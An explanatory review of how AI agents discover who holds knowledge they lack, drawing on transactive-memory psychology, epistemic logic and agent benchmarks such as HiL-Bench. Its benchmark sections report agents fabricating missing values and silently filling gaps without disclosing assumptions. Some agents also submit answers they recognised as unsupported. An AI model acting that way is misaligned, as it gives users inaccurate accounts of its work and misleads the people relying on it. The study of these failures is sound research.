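# How autonomous agents can find out who holds knowledge they lack

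## What does an agent have to work out before it can ask the right party?

An autonomous agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, choosing each based on the results of earlier ones. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software. While doing this work, an agent often lacks a fact that some person, database or other agent has, and it has to find out who has it. People face the same problem. Psychologists have studied how groups solve it through transactive memory, in which members divide up what to remember and share a sense of who knows what. Computer scientists have built search systems that look for experts, and logicians have worked out what it means to know that someone else knows something.

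### Agents, tools and unwritten knowledge

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent as a loop of planning how to make progress, acting, and observing the outcome. The language model does the planning, but it only produces text. The software around it, which they call the harness, turns that text into actions and returns the results as text. For example, if the model writes a request for a customer's record in the right format, the harness runs the lookup and adds the record to the model's input. Anything the model can set off in this way is a tool. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts everything from a calculator to a full desktop environment as a tool, and lists sending messages as one of the things a model can do with tools.

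Asking a colleague is mechanically another tool call, but the reply may take a day or never come, it can be worded however the colleague likes, and answering takes some of the colleague's time. An agent would do better to look the fact up if it were recorded anywhere.

The knowledge an agent lacks is often not written down anywhere it can read. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, points out that information an AI tool cannot reach cannot affect the tool's results, and that much of the reasoning behind a design survives only in a project's oral history. In *PRAXIS* (2026), a coding agent had to write a component that depended on an undocumented agreement between parts of a system. The agreement appeared nowhere in the requirement, the function's signature or the source code the agent could read, and the agent's code was well formed but failed every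 test.

One remedy is to write more down, or to have software do it. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes AI assistants that record decisions and their context while people work, without deliberate effort from anyone. By its own account, such a system captures only traces of people's experience, those that surface as they work with an AI system. It can't capture bodily skill or knowledge that an enterprise holds only collectively, and it would also miss what two people agree on aloud with no software in the room. Such agreements are easy to ask about, since either person could state them in a sentence. Schutz (1976), in *The Well-Informed Citizen*, an essay on the social distribution of knowledge first published in 1946, described our common stock of knowledge as a mere juxtaposition of systems that nobody has integrated.

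### A renewal quote

Suppose a software company's agent has to draft a renewal quote for a customer whose contract runs out this month. The agent has the old contract, the price list and the customer's e-mails, but no record of the largest discount the company will allow this customer. Ruth, who runs sales, and Tomas, from finance, set that limit at 12 per cent in a meeting in March, but neither wrote it down. The agent can message eight colleagues, including Ruth and Tomas.

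The agent in this story is the *seeker*, the agent that lacks a piece of knowledge its task requires. Ruth and Tomas are *holders*, a word that also covers a tool, a database or another agent that has what the seeker lacks. To get from the blank in the draft to a correct quote, the seeker has to do five things:

1. notice that the limit is missing;
2. judge that someone can supply it;
3. identify who that is;
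4. ask in a way that gets an answer;
5. use the answer.

The agent can get any one of these five wrong even if it gets the other four right. It may not notice that it lacks the discount limit, because last year's quote shows a discount of 15 per cent and it copies that figure. Reid and colleagues observe that language models are prone to fabricating answers and misstating their confidence, so the agent is just as likely to miss the gap by making up a limit. Or it may notice the gap, find nothing in the files, conclude that no limit exists and offer whatever the customer wants. It can also make the opposite mistake if Ruth and Tomas never set a limit, and hold up the quote for an answer that nobody has.

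The agent fails at identification if it writes to the account manager, who is the natural person to try but missed the meeting. If it picks Tomas but asks "Any thoughts on this renewal?", he may well reply that it looks fine, which is true but doesn't tell the agent what it needs to know. Even if Tomas replies "12 per cent, no more", the agent can still misuse the answer by leaving the old 15 in the template, or by opening with 12 when Tomas gave it as a ceiling.

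*College Student's Academic Help-Seeking Behavior* (Li, Che Hassan and Saharuddin, 2023) describes a similar breakdown for students, which Karabenick and Dembo outlined in eight steps: decide whether there is a problem, whether help is needed, whether to request it, what type of help to get and from whom, then ask, obtain the help and process it. Unlike the five steps, this list includes choosing between being given the answer and getting help to work it out. It has no step for judging whether anybody knows the answer, presumably because students can assume that their teacher does, but an agent in a company can't assume that anyone does.

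In tests, agents also fail at different steps. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, ran four OpenAI models, from gpt-5.2 to gpt-5.6-sol, on customer-service tasks in August 2026. In one setting, six simulated colleagues, played by language models, held the company's records and tools between them, and the agent was not told who held what. The agents failed in 118 of 216 runs. In 12 of those, the agent never approached anyone who held a missing fact; in 72, it approached a holder but did not get everything it needed; and in 19, it attempted the final action and got it wrong. The simulated colleagues also make mistakes and may have caused some of the 72 failures, but Hsu and Lu could not distinguish those from the agents' own failures.

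### What it means to know that someone knows

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, lets us state the seeker's problem exactly. An agent's information rules out some possible situations and leaves others open. The agent *knows that p* if p is true in every situation left open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who cannot see into a yard but can hear a hen clucking there. The yard may also contain a dog that never barks. Every situation Zoe cannot rule out has a hen in it, but only some have a dog, so she knows there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. Logicians write "a knows that p" as K_a p.

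This idea does not require a mind. Halpern and Moses (1990) applied it to computers on a network in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. They required only that a machine's knowledge depend on what it started with and what it has observed since, and that whatever it knows be true.

That second condition rules out what looks like the obvious description of a seeker. One would like to say that before it asks, the agent knows that Ruth knows that the limit is 12 per cent. Let a be the agent, b Ruth, and p the statement that the limit is 12 per cent. Then:

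- If b knows that p, then p is true (K_b p → p), because knowledge implies truth.
- This holds for any knower whatever, so a knows it: K_a (K_b p → p).
- Agents in this logic know what follows from what they know. So if a knows that b knows that p, a knows that p: K_a K_b p → K_a p.

The seeker needs to know that Ruth knows *whether* p. If it knew that Ruth knows that p, it would already know p and have nothing left to ask. Someone knows whether p if they know that p or know that not-p, and an outsider can be sure that one of these holds without knowing which. *Beyond knowing that* (Wang, 2016) treats "knows whether" as a separate notion, partly because this makes such layered states easy to write down. For example, I can know whether you know whether p without knowing whether p myself.

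A discount limit is a number, so "knows what" fits it even better. In Wang's definition, Ruth knows what the limit is if it has the same value in every situation she cannot rule out. In some of the situations the agent considers possible, the limit is 10 per cent and Ruth knows it is 10; in others, it is 12 and she knows it is 12. The agent therefore knows that Ruth knows the limit, but does not know the limit itself. A real agent will seldom be certain that Ruth knows. It will assign some probability to her knowing, and can use decision theory to work out whether that probability is high enough to justify bothering her.

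### Someone knows, but who?

The agent might learn from a calendar entry that "renewal limits" were on the agenda in March, and infer that whoever attended can supply the figure. It then knows that somebody knows the limit, but not who, because the entry doesn't list the attendees. In every situation consistent with the agent's information, some colleague knows the limit, but it might be Ruth in one and the account manager in another. The agent knows who it is only if the same colleague knows the limit in all of them. The second step requires only knowing that somebody knows, but the third requires knowing who.

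Epstein and Naumov (2020) conclude in *Epistemic Logic of Know-Who* that knowing who is always relative to a set of names. They begin with a California sheriff's spokesman who announced in 1981 that the police knew who had committed a double murder: the man deputies had dubbed the Night Stalker. The police took almost forty years to connect that name with the others he went by. An agent needs a name that its messaging tool accepts, so "whoever chaired the March meeting" is no use as an address, even if it correctly describes the holder. When the agent sends its question, it should be in the same position as the journalist they describe waiting for the press conference, who does not know who the murderer is but knows who knows.

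Groups raise a further difficulty because it's possible that no single member knows the missing fact. Halpern and Moses separate several senses in which a group G can know something, and two of them matter here. *Someone in G knows* p (S_G p) if at least one member does. G has *distributed knowledge* of p (D_G p) if a person who knew everything that each member knows would know p. Anything a member knows is therefore distributed knowledge, but a group can also have distributed knowledge of something no member knows. Suppose instead that Ruth knows only that this customer gets the public-sector limit, and Tomas knows only that the public-sector limit is 12 per cent. Neither knows the customer's limit, but it follows from what they know together. The agent has to ask both of them and work out the limit itself. Halpern and Moses point out that if all the members read from one shared memory,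 the different senses can become equivalent, which is roughly the position of a company that has written everything down in one place.

Ågotnes and Wáng (2021), in *Somebody Knows*, studied the "someone knows" notion on its own and found that it lacks some of the properties of individual knowledge. If someone knows the discount limit and someone knows the payment terms, it does not follow that anyone knows both, so an agent preparing a quote that needs both may have to ask two people. However, if two people between them know three facts, one of them must know at least two, and the same holds for any group when the facts outnumber the people. A harder problem for the agent is that a group can lack a fact without any member knowing that the group lacks it. Ruth may have forgotten the limit and suppose that Tomas remembers it, while Tomas has forgotten it and supposes that Ruth does. Each would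 send the agent to the other, and the agent would need both replies to learn that neither has the figure.

The logic helps much less with the first step and the last. Its strongest standard version includes the principle that an agent which does not know something knows that it does not know it. If real agents were like that, they would notice every gap automatically. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, the standard models also start from a complete list of the statements that matter, so they leave out the agent to which a question has never occurred. The coding agent in *PRAXIS* was in that position, because nothing it could observe indicated that anything was missing. As for the last step, the logic makes knowledge true by definition, whereas colleagues misremember. If Tomas is wrongly sure that the limit is 15 per cent, he does not hold the knowledge, but his reply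 will look exactly like one from someone who does.

### Counting hits and misses

Researchers compare ways of choosing whom to ask using two measures from the study of search engines. *Precision* is the share of the parties asked that were the right ones to ask. *Recall* is the share of the right parties that the seeker asked. In the original story, the seeker can reach eight colleagues, two of whom, Ruth and Tomas, know the limit.

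| Whom the agent asks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Tomas and three colleagues who do not know | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| All eight colleagues | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| The account manager | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |

Writing to everybody guarantees perfect recall but interrupts six people who don't have the answer. This quote needs only one good answer, so the first row is the best possible result, even though the agent has missed half the holders. The agent would need to reach both Ruth and Tomas if each had only part of what it needs to finish the quote, or if one of them might have the figure wrong, since it would need the other's answer to find out.

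## How do groups of people keep track of who knows what?

Someone who had worked at the company for years would know that Ruth and Tomas decide such matters as the discount limit, and would ask one of them instead of writing to all eight colleagues. The social psychologist Daniel Wegner, with Toni Giuliano and Paula Hertel, described this kind of knowledge in couples in 1985. *Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1987) developed it into a theory of how groups divide up the work of remembering. For example, one partner in a couple may not know where the candles are but can still find them in a blackout by asking the other, who does.

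### Three processes

People cannot read each other's memories, so each needs some record of what the others know. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) compares people to separate computers that share memory by each keeping a *directory*, a short record of what the others hold. A directory can be anything that records who knows or can do what, from a person's impression of her colleagues to a registry of software agents.

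Wegner (1995) later named the processes that keep such a system going:

- *directory updating*: members learn who knows what;
- *information allocation*: they send new information to the member responsible for it;
- *retrieval coordination*: they plan how to get it back, using what they know about who has it.

Suppose a salesman at the company gets an e-mail about a change to public-sector discounts. He has no use for it, but he knows that Ruth handles discounts, so he forwards it to her and forgets about it. Two months later he has a public-sector customer and asks her about the discount. She answers correctly, and he becomes more confident that she is the person to ask. Argote and Ren (2012) describe this cycle in *Transactive Memory Systems*. A member who answers questions in a field becomes known for it, colleagues then send her new information about it, and she learns still more.

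A staff list helps only with retrieval, not with allocation, which puts the answer in advance where people will later look for it. The agent drafting the renewal quote took no part in allocation. It arrives after its colleagues have already learned the facts, so it has to reconstruct the directory of who knows what that they built up by working together.

Allocation can also fail without anyone noticing. Wegner and colleagues point out that when a couple's responsibilities shift, both partners may store the same information, or neither may store it because each leaves it to the other. In a company, this is one way Ruth and Tomas could each come to assume that the other has the figure.

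### Judging who knows what

With strangers, people rely on stereotypes about age, sex and similar traits. Wegner and colleagues tested how well this works by asking both members of each pair which of them would know more about each of seven topics, including food, history and television. Couples who had been dating for at least three months agreed on an average of 5.52 topics. Strangers, who could compare themselves only with a typical member of the opposite sex, agreed on 4.04, where guessing would give 3.5.

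But two people who share a stereotype will agree about who knows what even when the stereotype doesn't fit them. Craig, in *Transactive memory and gender stereotypes*, gave groups word-recall and general-knowledge tasks and concluded that their beliefs about who knew what rested partly on gender stereotypes. In such a group, a woman who knows about engines may never be asked about them.

Roles are better evidence, because a role changes what a person hears about. Once one partner agrees to do the bills, that partner gets the financial news and soon knows more about the couple's finances. But the same job covers different knowledge in different teams. Argote and Ren imagine a market researcher who is good at writing survey questions and moves to a new team. Everyone there assumes she will also handle the sampling, which someone else did on her old team.

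People also judge who knows about something by their access to information, such as who heard about it first, who spent the longest on it, or who heard about it most recently. The agent reasoned this way when it inferred from a calendar entry that the people at the March meeting would know the limit. Access is better evidence that someone received a fact than that they still remember it.

What people reveal about themselves is a less reliable guide. Wegner and colleagues suggest that if your partner likes the zoo, you may infer that he knows about animals, but he may like the zoo without knowing much about them. They add that people who realize they know little about a subject will assume a partner knows more, since almost anybody would know more than they do.

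Past performance is often the most reliable evidence of what someone knows, but a good record depends partly on the people they worked with. Argote and Ren cite Huckman and Pisano's 2006 study of surgeons who performed the same operation in different hospitals, with dramatically different results. Similarly, a colleague who always had the right figure may have got it from the person at the next desk.

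### Couples and strangers

Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 couples to test whether partners divide remembering between them. They kept some couples together and split up the rest, pairing each person with a stranger from another couple. Each pair studied 64 sentences, four to a card and 30 seconds per card, without talking. Every sentence had an underlined item from one of seven topics ("Yeasts reproduce by budding", for instance, belonged to science). The researchers told everyone to remember the items as a pair and to expect a joint test.

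In half the conditions, the researchers also gave each partner a set of topics to be "the expert" in. They took each division of topics from an earlier participant's answers, so it suited the pair only by chance. They then separated the partners, asked each to write down whatever they remembered, and counted the items that at least one partner had recalled.

| Pair | No topics assigned | Topics assigned |
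|---|---|---|
| Couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

(The paper also prints 25.43 and 30.78 for the strangers, but those means don't fit its own significance tests.)

When no topics were assigned, couples remembered about four more items than strangers. This difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test, and Wegner and colleagues do not call it robust. Assigning topics had a clearer effect on couples, who then remembered nearly eight fewer items. Strangers seemed to remember slightly more with assigned topics, but that difference could have been due to chance.

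The researchers' explanation is that the new division of labour interfered with the unspoken one couples already had. If interference were the only cause, couples should have done worst on topics the experimenter had moved from one partner to the other. But they fell significantly behind strangers only on topics that a partner already regarded as his or her own and was then officially assigned, where they recalled 17 per cent against the strangers' 28. Wegner and colleagues suggest that spelling out an unspoken arrangement may disrupt it, as thinking about a tennis stroke can spoil it. They did not predict this result, and only 21 pairs supplied complete data for it.

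### Radios

Work groups are a closer match for the agent's situation. In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups of three and others alone. A week later, everyone recalled the procedure and built a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained together stayed in their groups, while those who had trained alone joined new ones. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

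Groups that train together might do better for reasons other than knowing who is good at what. Their members may like each other more, or have had practice at working in a group. In follow-up experiments, Moreland and colleagues gave a team-building exercise to some groups whose members had trained individually, but it did not bring them up to the level of groups that had trained together. They also trained some people in groups and then reshuffled them, and the reshuffled groups lost the advantage. The advantage therefore depended on members knowing their particular colleagues, not just on practice at group work in general.

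That still left the possibility that training together improves communication. Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000), in *Exploring the Performance Benefits of Group Training*, tested this by adding a condition in which people trained alone, never talked during training, and then received written rankings of their new group's members on the skills involved. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together, and better than groups whose members had trained alone and received no rankings.

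This is encouraging for any newcomer, since it means that somebody can hand over a working directory of who knows what on paper. The radio builders received true information, drawn from how each member had performed in training, and had no arrangement of their own for it to disturb. The couples did worse when an experimenter told them who was to be the expert in what, but that division was arbitrary and came on top of one they already used. An agent that joins a long-established team with an official chart of responsibilities could be in either position, depending on whether the chart matches what people actually do.

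### Measuring it at work

Researchers who study real teams seldom have a radio to inspect, so they mostly use a questionnaire that Kyle Lewis published in 2003. Its three dimensions, as *Transactive memory systems scale for couples* defines them, are:

- *specialisation*, the extent to which members have unique knowledge;
- *credibility*, the extent to which they find each other's knowledge believable;
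- *coordination*, the extent to which they can work together and get at each other's expertise.

A later field study by Lewis, *Knowledge and Performance in Knowledge-Worker Teams*, followed 64 consulting teams of business students, 261 people in all. Transactive memory emerged while the teams planned their projects and matured with the kind and amount of their communication. Teams with more of it tended to perform better. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that laboratory and field studies have consistently found this positive relationship. In the field studies, though, success may also have made colleagues seem more credible.

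Members answer the questionnaire by saying whether they trust and can draw on each other's knowledge, but a team could answer yes to everything and still be wrong about who knows what. This limitation matters more to an agent than to a manager. Brandon and Hollingshead (2004), in *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, distinguish *accuracy*, whether members' beliefs about each other's expertise are true, from *sharedness*, whether members hold the same beliefs. If all eight colleagues wrongly believe that the account manager knows the discount limit, their belief is perfectly shared, but an agent that consults any of them will go to the wrong person.

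### When it helps, and how it decays

People who try to remember things together usually recall less than the same number of people working alone whose lists are then combined. Psychologists call this collaborative inhibition. *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring* (2024) found this effect among strangers and acquaintances but not among couples and friends. It suggests that transactive memory explains the difference, though friends also differ from strangers in other ways.

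Ren, Carley and Argote (2006), in *The Contingent Effects of Transactive Memory*, simulated groups on a computer to explore conditions that would be hard to set up in a laboratory. Knowing who knows what made groups faster, because members found knowledge sooner, and improved their decisions, because members coordinated tasks and judged contributions better. Decision quality improved more in small groups, while speed improved more in large groups and when tasks or knowledge kept changing. The effect of size on speed seems plausible, because someone in a team of four can ask everybody, but that takes too long in a company of four hundred. The results come from simulated people, although Ren and colleagues checked the model against laboratory findings.

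The finding about change is awkward because change also ruins a directory. In the experiment with couples, the average pair recalled about 23 items that only one partner remembered and about five that both did. Dividing knowledge this way lets two people remember more between them, but when one leaves, the other loses access to most of what that person knows. Software developers use the term "truck factor" for the danger of having only one or two people who hold critical knowledge.

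Lewis and colleagues found in a 2007 study that when some of a group's members were replaced, the old-timers tended to keep using the structure they had developed with the original group, and performance suffered. Getting the old-timers to reflect on what the group now knew helped to avoid this. Argote and Ren note that routines survive turnover better than knowledge of who knows what, since a routine specifies the steps without depending on who performs them. For example, the rule "Discounts above 10 per cent need a limit from the head of sales" still works after Ruth leaves, unlike "ask Ruth", as long as somebody knows who the head of sales is.

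Beliefs about who knows what can go out of date even when nobody leaves. Ruth may hand discounts over to a deputy and tell only the people who happen to ask. According to *Hivemind*, the practical weakness of transactive memory is that people have to keep it updated. Software that imitates it needs the same upkeep. In human teams, much of the updating happens incidentally in ordinary conversation, so people who work remotely or have just arrived know less about who knows what.

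### When nobody knows there is anything to ask

So far the person looking for knowledge has known roughly what was missing, but groups also fail when no member suspects that the others have anything to add. Suppose four colleagues must choose between two suppliers. Supplier A has eight points in its favour and four against, and supplier B has four of each. All four colleagues have heard every point against A and every point in favour of B, but the points in favour of A and against B are scattered among them.

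| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| What each colleague knows | 2 for, 4 against | 4 for, 1 against |
| What the four know between them | 8 for, 4 against | 4 for, 4 against |

Each member of the group prefers B, and they will probably agree on it quickly, even though A is better and together they have all the information they need to see that. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. The facts everyone shares favour the wrong choice, and members can find the right one only by pooling what each alone knows. In epistemic logic terms, the group has distributed knowledge that A has more in its favour, although no member knows it.

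*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested groups of four students who had to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83 per cent of the groups picked the best candidate. When each member had read only part of it, and no one's part showed which candidate was best (a "hidden profile"), 18 per cent did.

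Part of the explanation is that a fact several people know has several chances of coming up, as Stasser and Titus later pointed out. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, and n people know it, the chance that somebody mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76 per cent of the time, and a fact that only one member knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. Discussion therefore tends to go over what everybody already knew, even if nobody is holding anything back. People also tend to argue for the choice they came in with, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

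Knowing who knows what helps a group bring out information that only one member has. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) gave groups of three a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about a different suspect. Privately telling members that they would be the expert on one suspect did little to bring out the clues that only they had. Announcing each member's expertise to the whole group brought out more of those clues. Members who know they have special information may still keep quiet, but once the rest of the group knows too, the others have a reason to ask them and to take their answers seriously when nobody else can confirm them.

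*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information, and they mentioned far more of the facts everybody had than of the facts only one member had. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the uniquely held facts. How many of these facts came up mattered more than how much of the discussion they took up, so a group gains more by mentioning each one once than by dwelling on a few. Whether members met in person or communicated through computers made no difference. Researchers have since given hidden profiles to groups of language models.

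### People's sense of what an AI system knows

Wegner's theory assumes partners who learn about each other. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (2025) recounts an argument that the theory shouldn't be extended to technology, because a photo album or a search engine has little or no model of what its user knows and so cannot help divide up what each of them remembers. Generative AI may be changing that, but Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, considers it an open question whether teams of people and AI agents could develop transactive memory.

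The available studies suggest a lopsided arrangement. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 knowledge workers, 11 of whom used generative AI daily or almost daily and the other three several times a week. The workers had a fairly clear view of what it was good for. They trusted it to polish text whose content they had already checked, but distrusted it on facts that were new to them. In effect, they treated it as a source whose answers needed checking. One of them contrasted this with a supervisor, whose word she simply accepted.

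The AI, in turn, seemed to keep little track of what its users knew. It seemed to learn something of a user's background during a conversation, but one interviewee said, "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again." Interviewees also found it passive, whereas a colleague who knows what you know may come to you unprompted. Assistants that keep notes between conversations should have less trouble remembering their users. The study recorded only what interviewees reported, and all of them were regular users, so it can't show whether people's beliefs about the AI were correct.

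An observational study offers harder evidence, though it dates from 2023 and so reflects the AI systems of that time. Bienefeld and colleagues watched intensive-care teams that had access to an AI diagnostic agent in a simulated clinical setting. According to *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026), teams that treated the agent as a source of knowledge produced more new hypotheses and spoke up more, but only if they were already among the better-performing teams. Bienefeld and colleagues partly attribute this to whether members understood how the AI arrived at its knowledge, and so how far to trust it.

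AI could also affect what colleagues know about each other. *When AI Joins the Team!* (Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 152 software professionals, all of whom already used AI tools. Those who used AI more in work that called for specialist knowledge also consulted their colleagues more and reported less fragmented knowledge in their teams. The study had looked for the opposite association, because if people keep their directories current by consulting one another, a developer who takes every question to an AI tool will gradually lose track of who knows what. A survey cannot show which habit came first, and developers who like asking questions may simply ask both AI and their colleagues more.

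## Do agents notice when they lack something that someone else knows?

An agent has to notice that it lacks information before a directory of who knows what can help it. Researchers test this first step on its own by leaving facts out of the agent's task and giving it one person who knows them, so it doesn't have to work out whom to ask.

### Why a model guesses

A language model writes what is likely to come next, given its training and the text in front of it. At the discount line of a renewal quote, a number is likely to come next, and the model can supply a plausible one because its training included many quotes. It produces an invented 10 per cent in the same way as a 10 per cent it has just read in a policy document.

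*ACCORD* (2026) examined 60 failed runs of an agent built on GPT-5-mini, half in simulated everyday apps and half in simulated household tasks. In some runs, the agent already had the information it needed but didn't use it. In others, it had never obtained the information, and *ACCORD* found that the agent treated looking things up as optional whenever it was confident enough in its prior expectations, even if they didn't fit its environment.

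This kind of gap differs from doubt about a general fact. If someone asks a model when a treaty was signed, the answer may have appeared in its training text many times, once or never, and the model's confidence can roughly reflect how often. More training can improve both the answer and the confidence. But no training text contains the limit that Ruth and Tomas agreed on in March. The model may be confident and correct about what such limits usually are, and still have no information about this one.

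Methods that look for signs of doubt can therefore miss local gaps. ClarifyGPT, for example, has a model write several programs for the same request and asks the user about points on which they behave differently. If every program follows the same convention, ClarifyGPT won't ask about it, even if this user wanted something else. The programs can also differ in ways that don't matter. *CONTRA* (2026), which tested coding agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions, while methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary ones.

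Ordinary software can sometimes detect the gap, because a tool comes with a list of the values it requires. *System 1 agents* (2026) gave agents 174 requests that each lacked a required value. The correct response was to choose the right tool, fill in the values the user had stated and report the missing one. Agents built on large language models did this in at most 5.7 per cent of cases, and even the most accurate of them invented the missing value in 27.6 per cent. They often declined the request, so some may have noticed a problem without telling the user what they needed. The paper's proposed alternative, which leaves a missing value for the user to supply, responded correctly in 86 to 94 per cent of cases. This design works when a field is empty, but it wouldn't help an agent that fills the discount field with last year's 15 per cent.

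A guess does less harm if the agent admits to it. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, with a language model playing the user. Most GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, tended to state their assumptions, although the smaller models in both families did so less. Qwen 3.7 and Google's models (Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4) often filled in missing information without asking the user or mentioning that they had done so. A traveller who relies on public transport could book a hotel based on such a plan before discovering that it assumes a car.

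### Planting gaps: HiL-Bench

Most tests of coding agents supply everything the task requires and score only the result, so an agent that makes a lucky guess scores the same as one that asked. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, set out to tell the two apart. Their test, which the company Scale AI published in April 2026, has 300 tasks: 150 in software engineering and 150 that require a database query in the language SQL. The researchers chose tasks that leading models could usually solve, then had specialists plant between three and five gaps in each, 1,131 in all. The gaps are of three kinds:

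- *missing information* (42 per cent): a query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing says how quick;
- *ambiguous requests* (36 per cent): a query must cover "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently;
- *contradictory information* (22 per cent): a request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in southern California.

An agent can fill a gap only by calling a tool named ask_human(). A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, responds to these calls using a list of the task's gaps and their answers. If the agent's question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns its answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers two gaps gets an answer to only one. The instructions tell every agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it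 can't resolve something itself, according to *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Scale Labs' public ranking of models on the test.

The researchers rejected any gap that a competent engineer could fill by convention, such as retrying a failed connection three times. They also kept only tasks that reference models passed at most 5 per cent of the time without the tool, so an agent that passes has almost certainly asked.

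To score the asking itself, Trinh and colleagues apply precision (P) to the agent's questions, counting those that target a real gap, and recall (R) to the gaps, counting those it asks about. Their measure, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, and four of them each address a different gap. Recall is 4/5, or 80 per cent, and precision is 4/50, or 8 per cent. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.80 × 0.08 / 0.88, or about 14.5 per cent. Their ordinary average would be 44 per cent, but the harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

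The researchers tested four models current in early 2026. The pass rates below are the share of tasks a model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing information supplied and then with only ask_human() to get it.

| Model | Passed, told everything | Passed, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
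| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

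The pass rates make the models look worse at noticing than they were, because an agent must fill every gap to pass. If a task has four gaps and an agent finds each with a probability of 61 per cent, independently of the others, it finds all four in only 14 per cent of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36 per cent of the time. That is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 managed on the database tasks. (The same sum gives GPT-5.4 less than 1 per cent, so the gaps it found can't have been spread evenly over the tasks.)

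Every model except GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 noticed far fewer gaps in the software tasks than in the database tasks, and none noticed as many as 40 per cent of the gaps in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that software tasks rely on general engineering practice, which the models have learned well, so they default to a common pattern. A database question about "quick pit stops" depends on a definition specific to one organisation, which makes it slightly easier to recognise that the definition is missing.

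### Noticing takes work

Most of the planted gaps cannot be detected from the instructions alone. The researchers checked this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks in a setting where it could call ask_human() but could not inspect the database, run a query or look up business rules. Its recall fell from 61 per cent to 11 per cent. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the wording of the task.

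An agent that asks all its questions before it starts will therefore miss most of what it needs to know. The agent drafting the renewal quote may not notice that "prepare a renewal for this customer" leaves out the discount limit until it gets to the discount.

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type of failure. The two GPT models mostly acted confidently on wrong beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" despite a statement in the business notes that no such column existed in the database. Access to ask_human() barely changed how these models failed, because they so rarely noticed a gap. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task. Each question can fill only one gap, so its questions could have covered at most about a quarter of the gaps.

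Gemini 3.1 Pro asked much more on the database tasks, an average of 6.6 questions per task, but nearly two-thirds of them were irrelevant. When it could ask questions, it stalled less often and acted more often, usually wrongly.

Claude Opus 4.6, the only model that stated outright that a task was infeasible, sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer regardless. It did so in 45 per cent of 20 failed database runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up and had nobody to ask. With ask_human() available, the share was 40 per cent of another 20 such failures, or eight runs. These numbers are small, but they show that an agent can notice a gap, have someone to ask and still not ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that models also differed widely in how they approached asking on LHAW, a set of 285 underspecified tasks.

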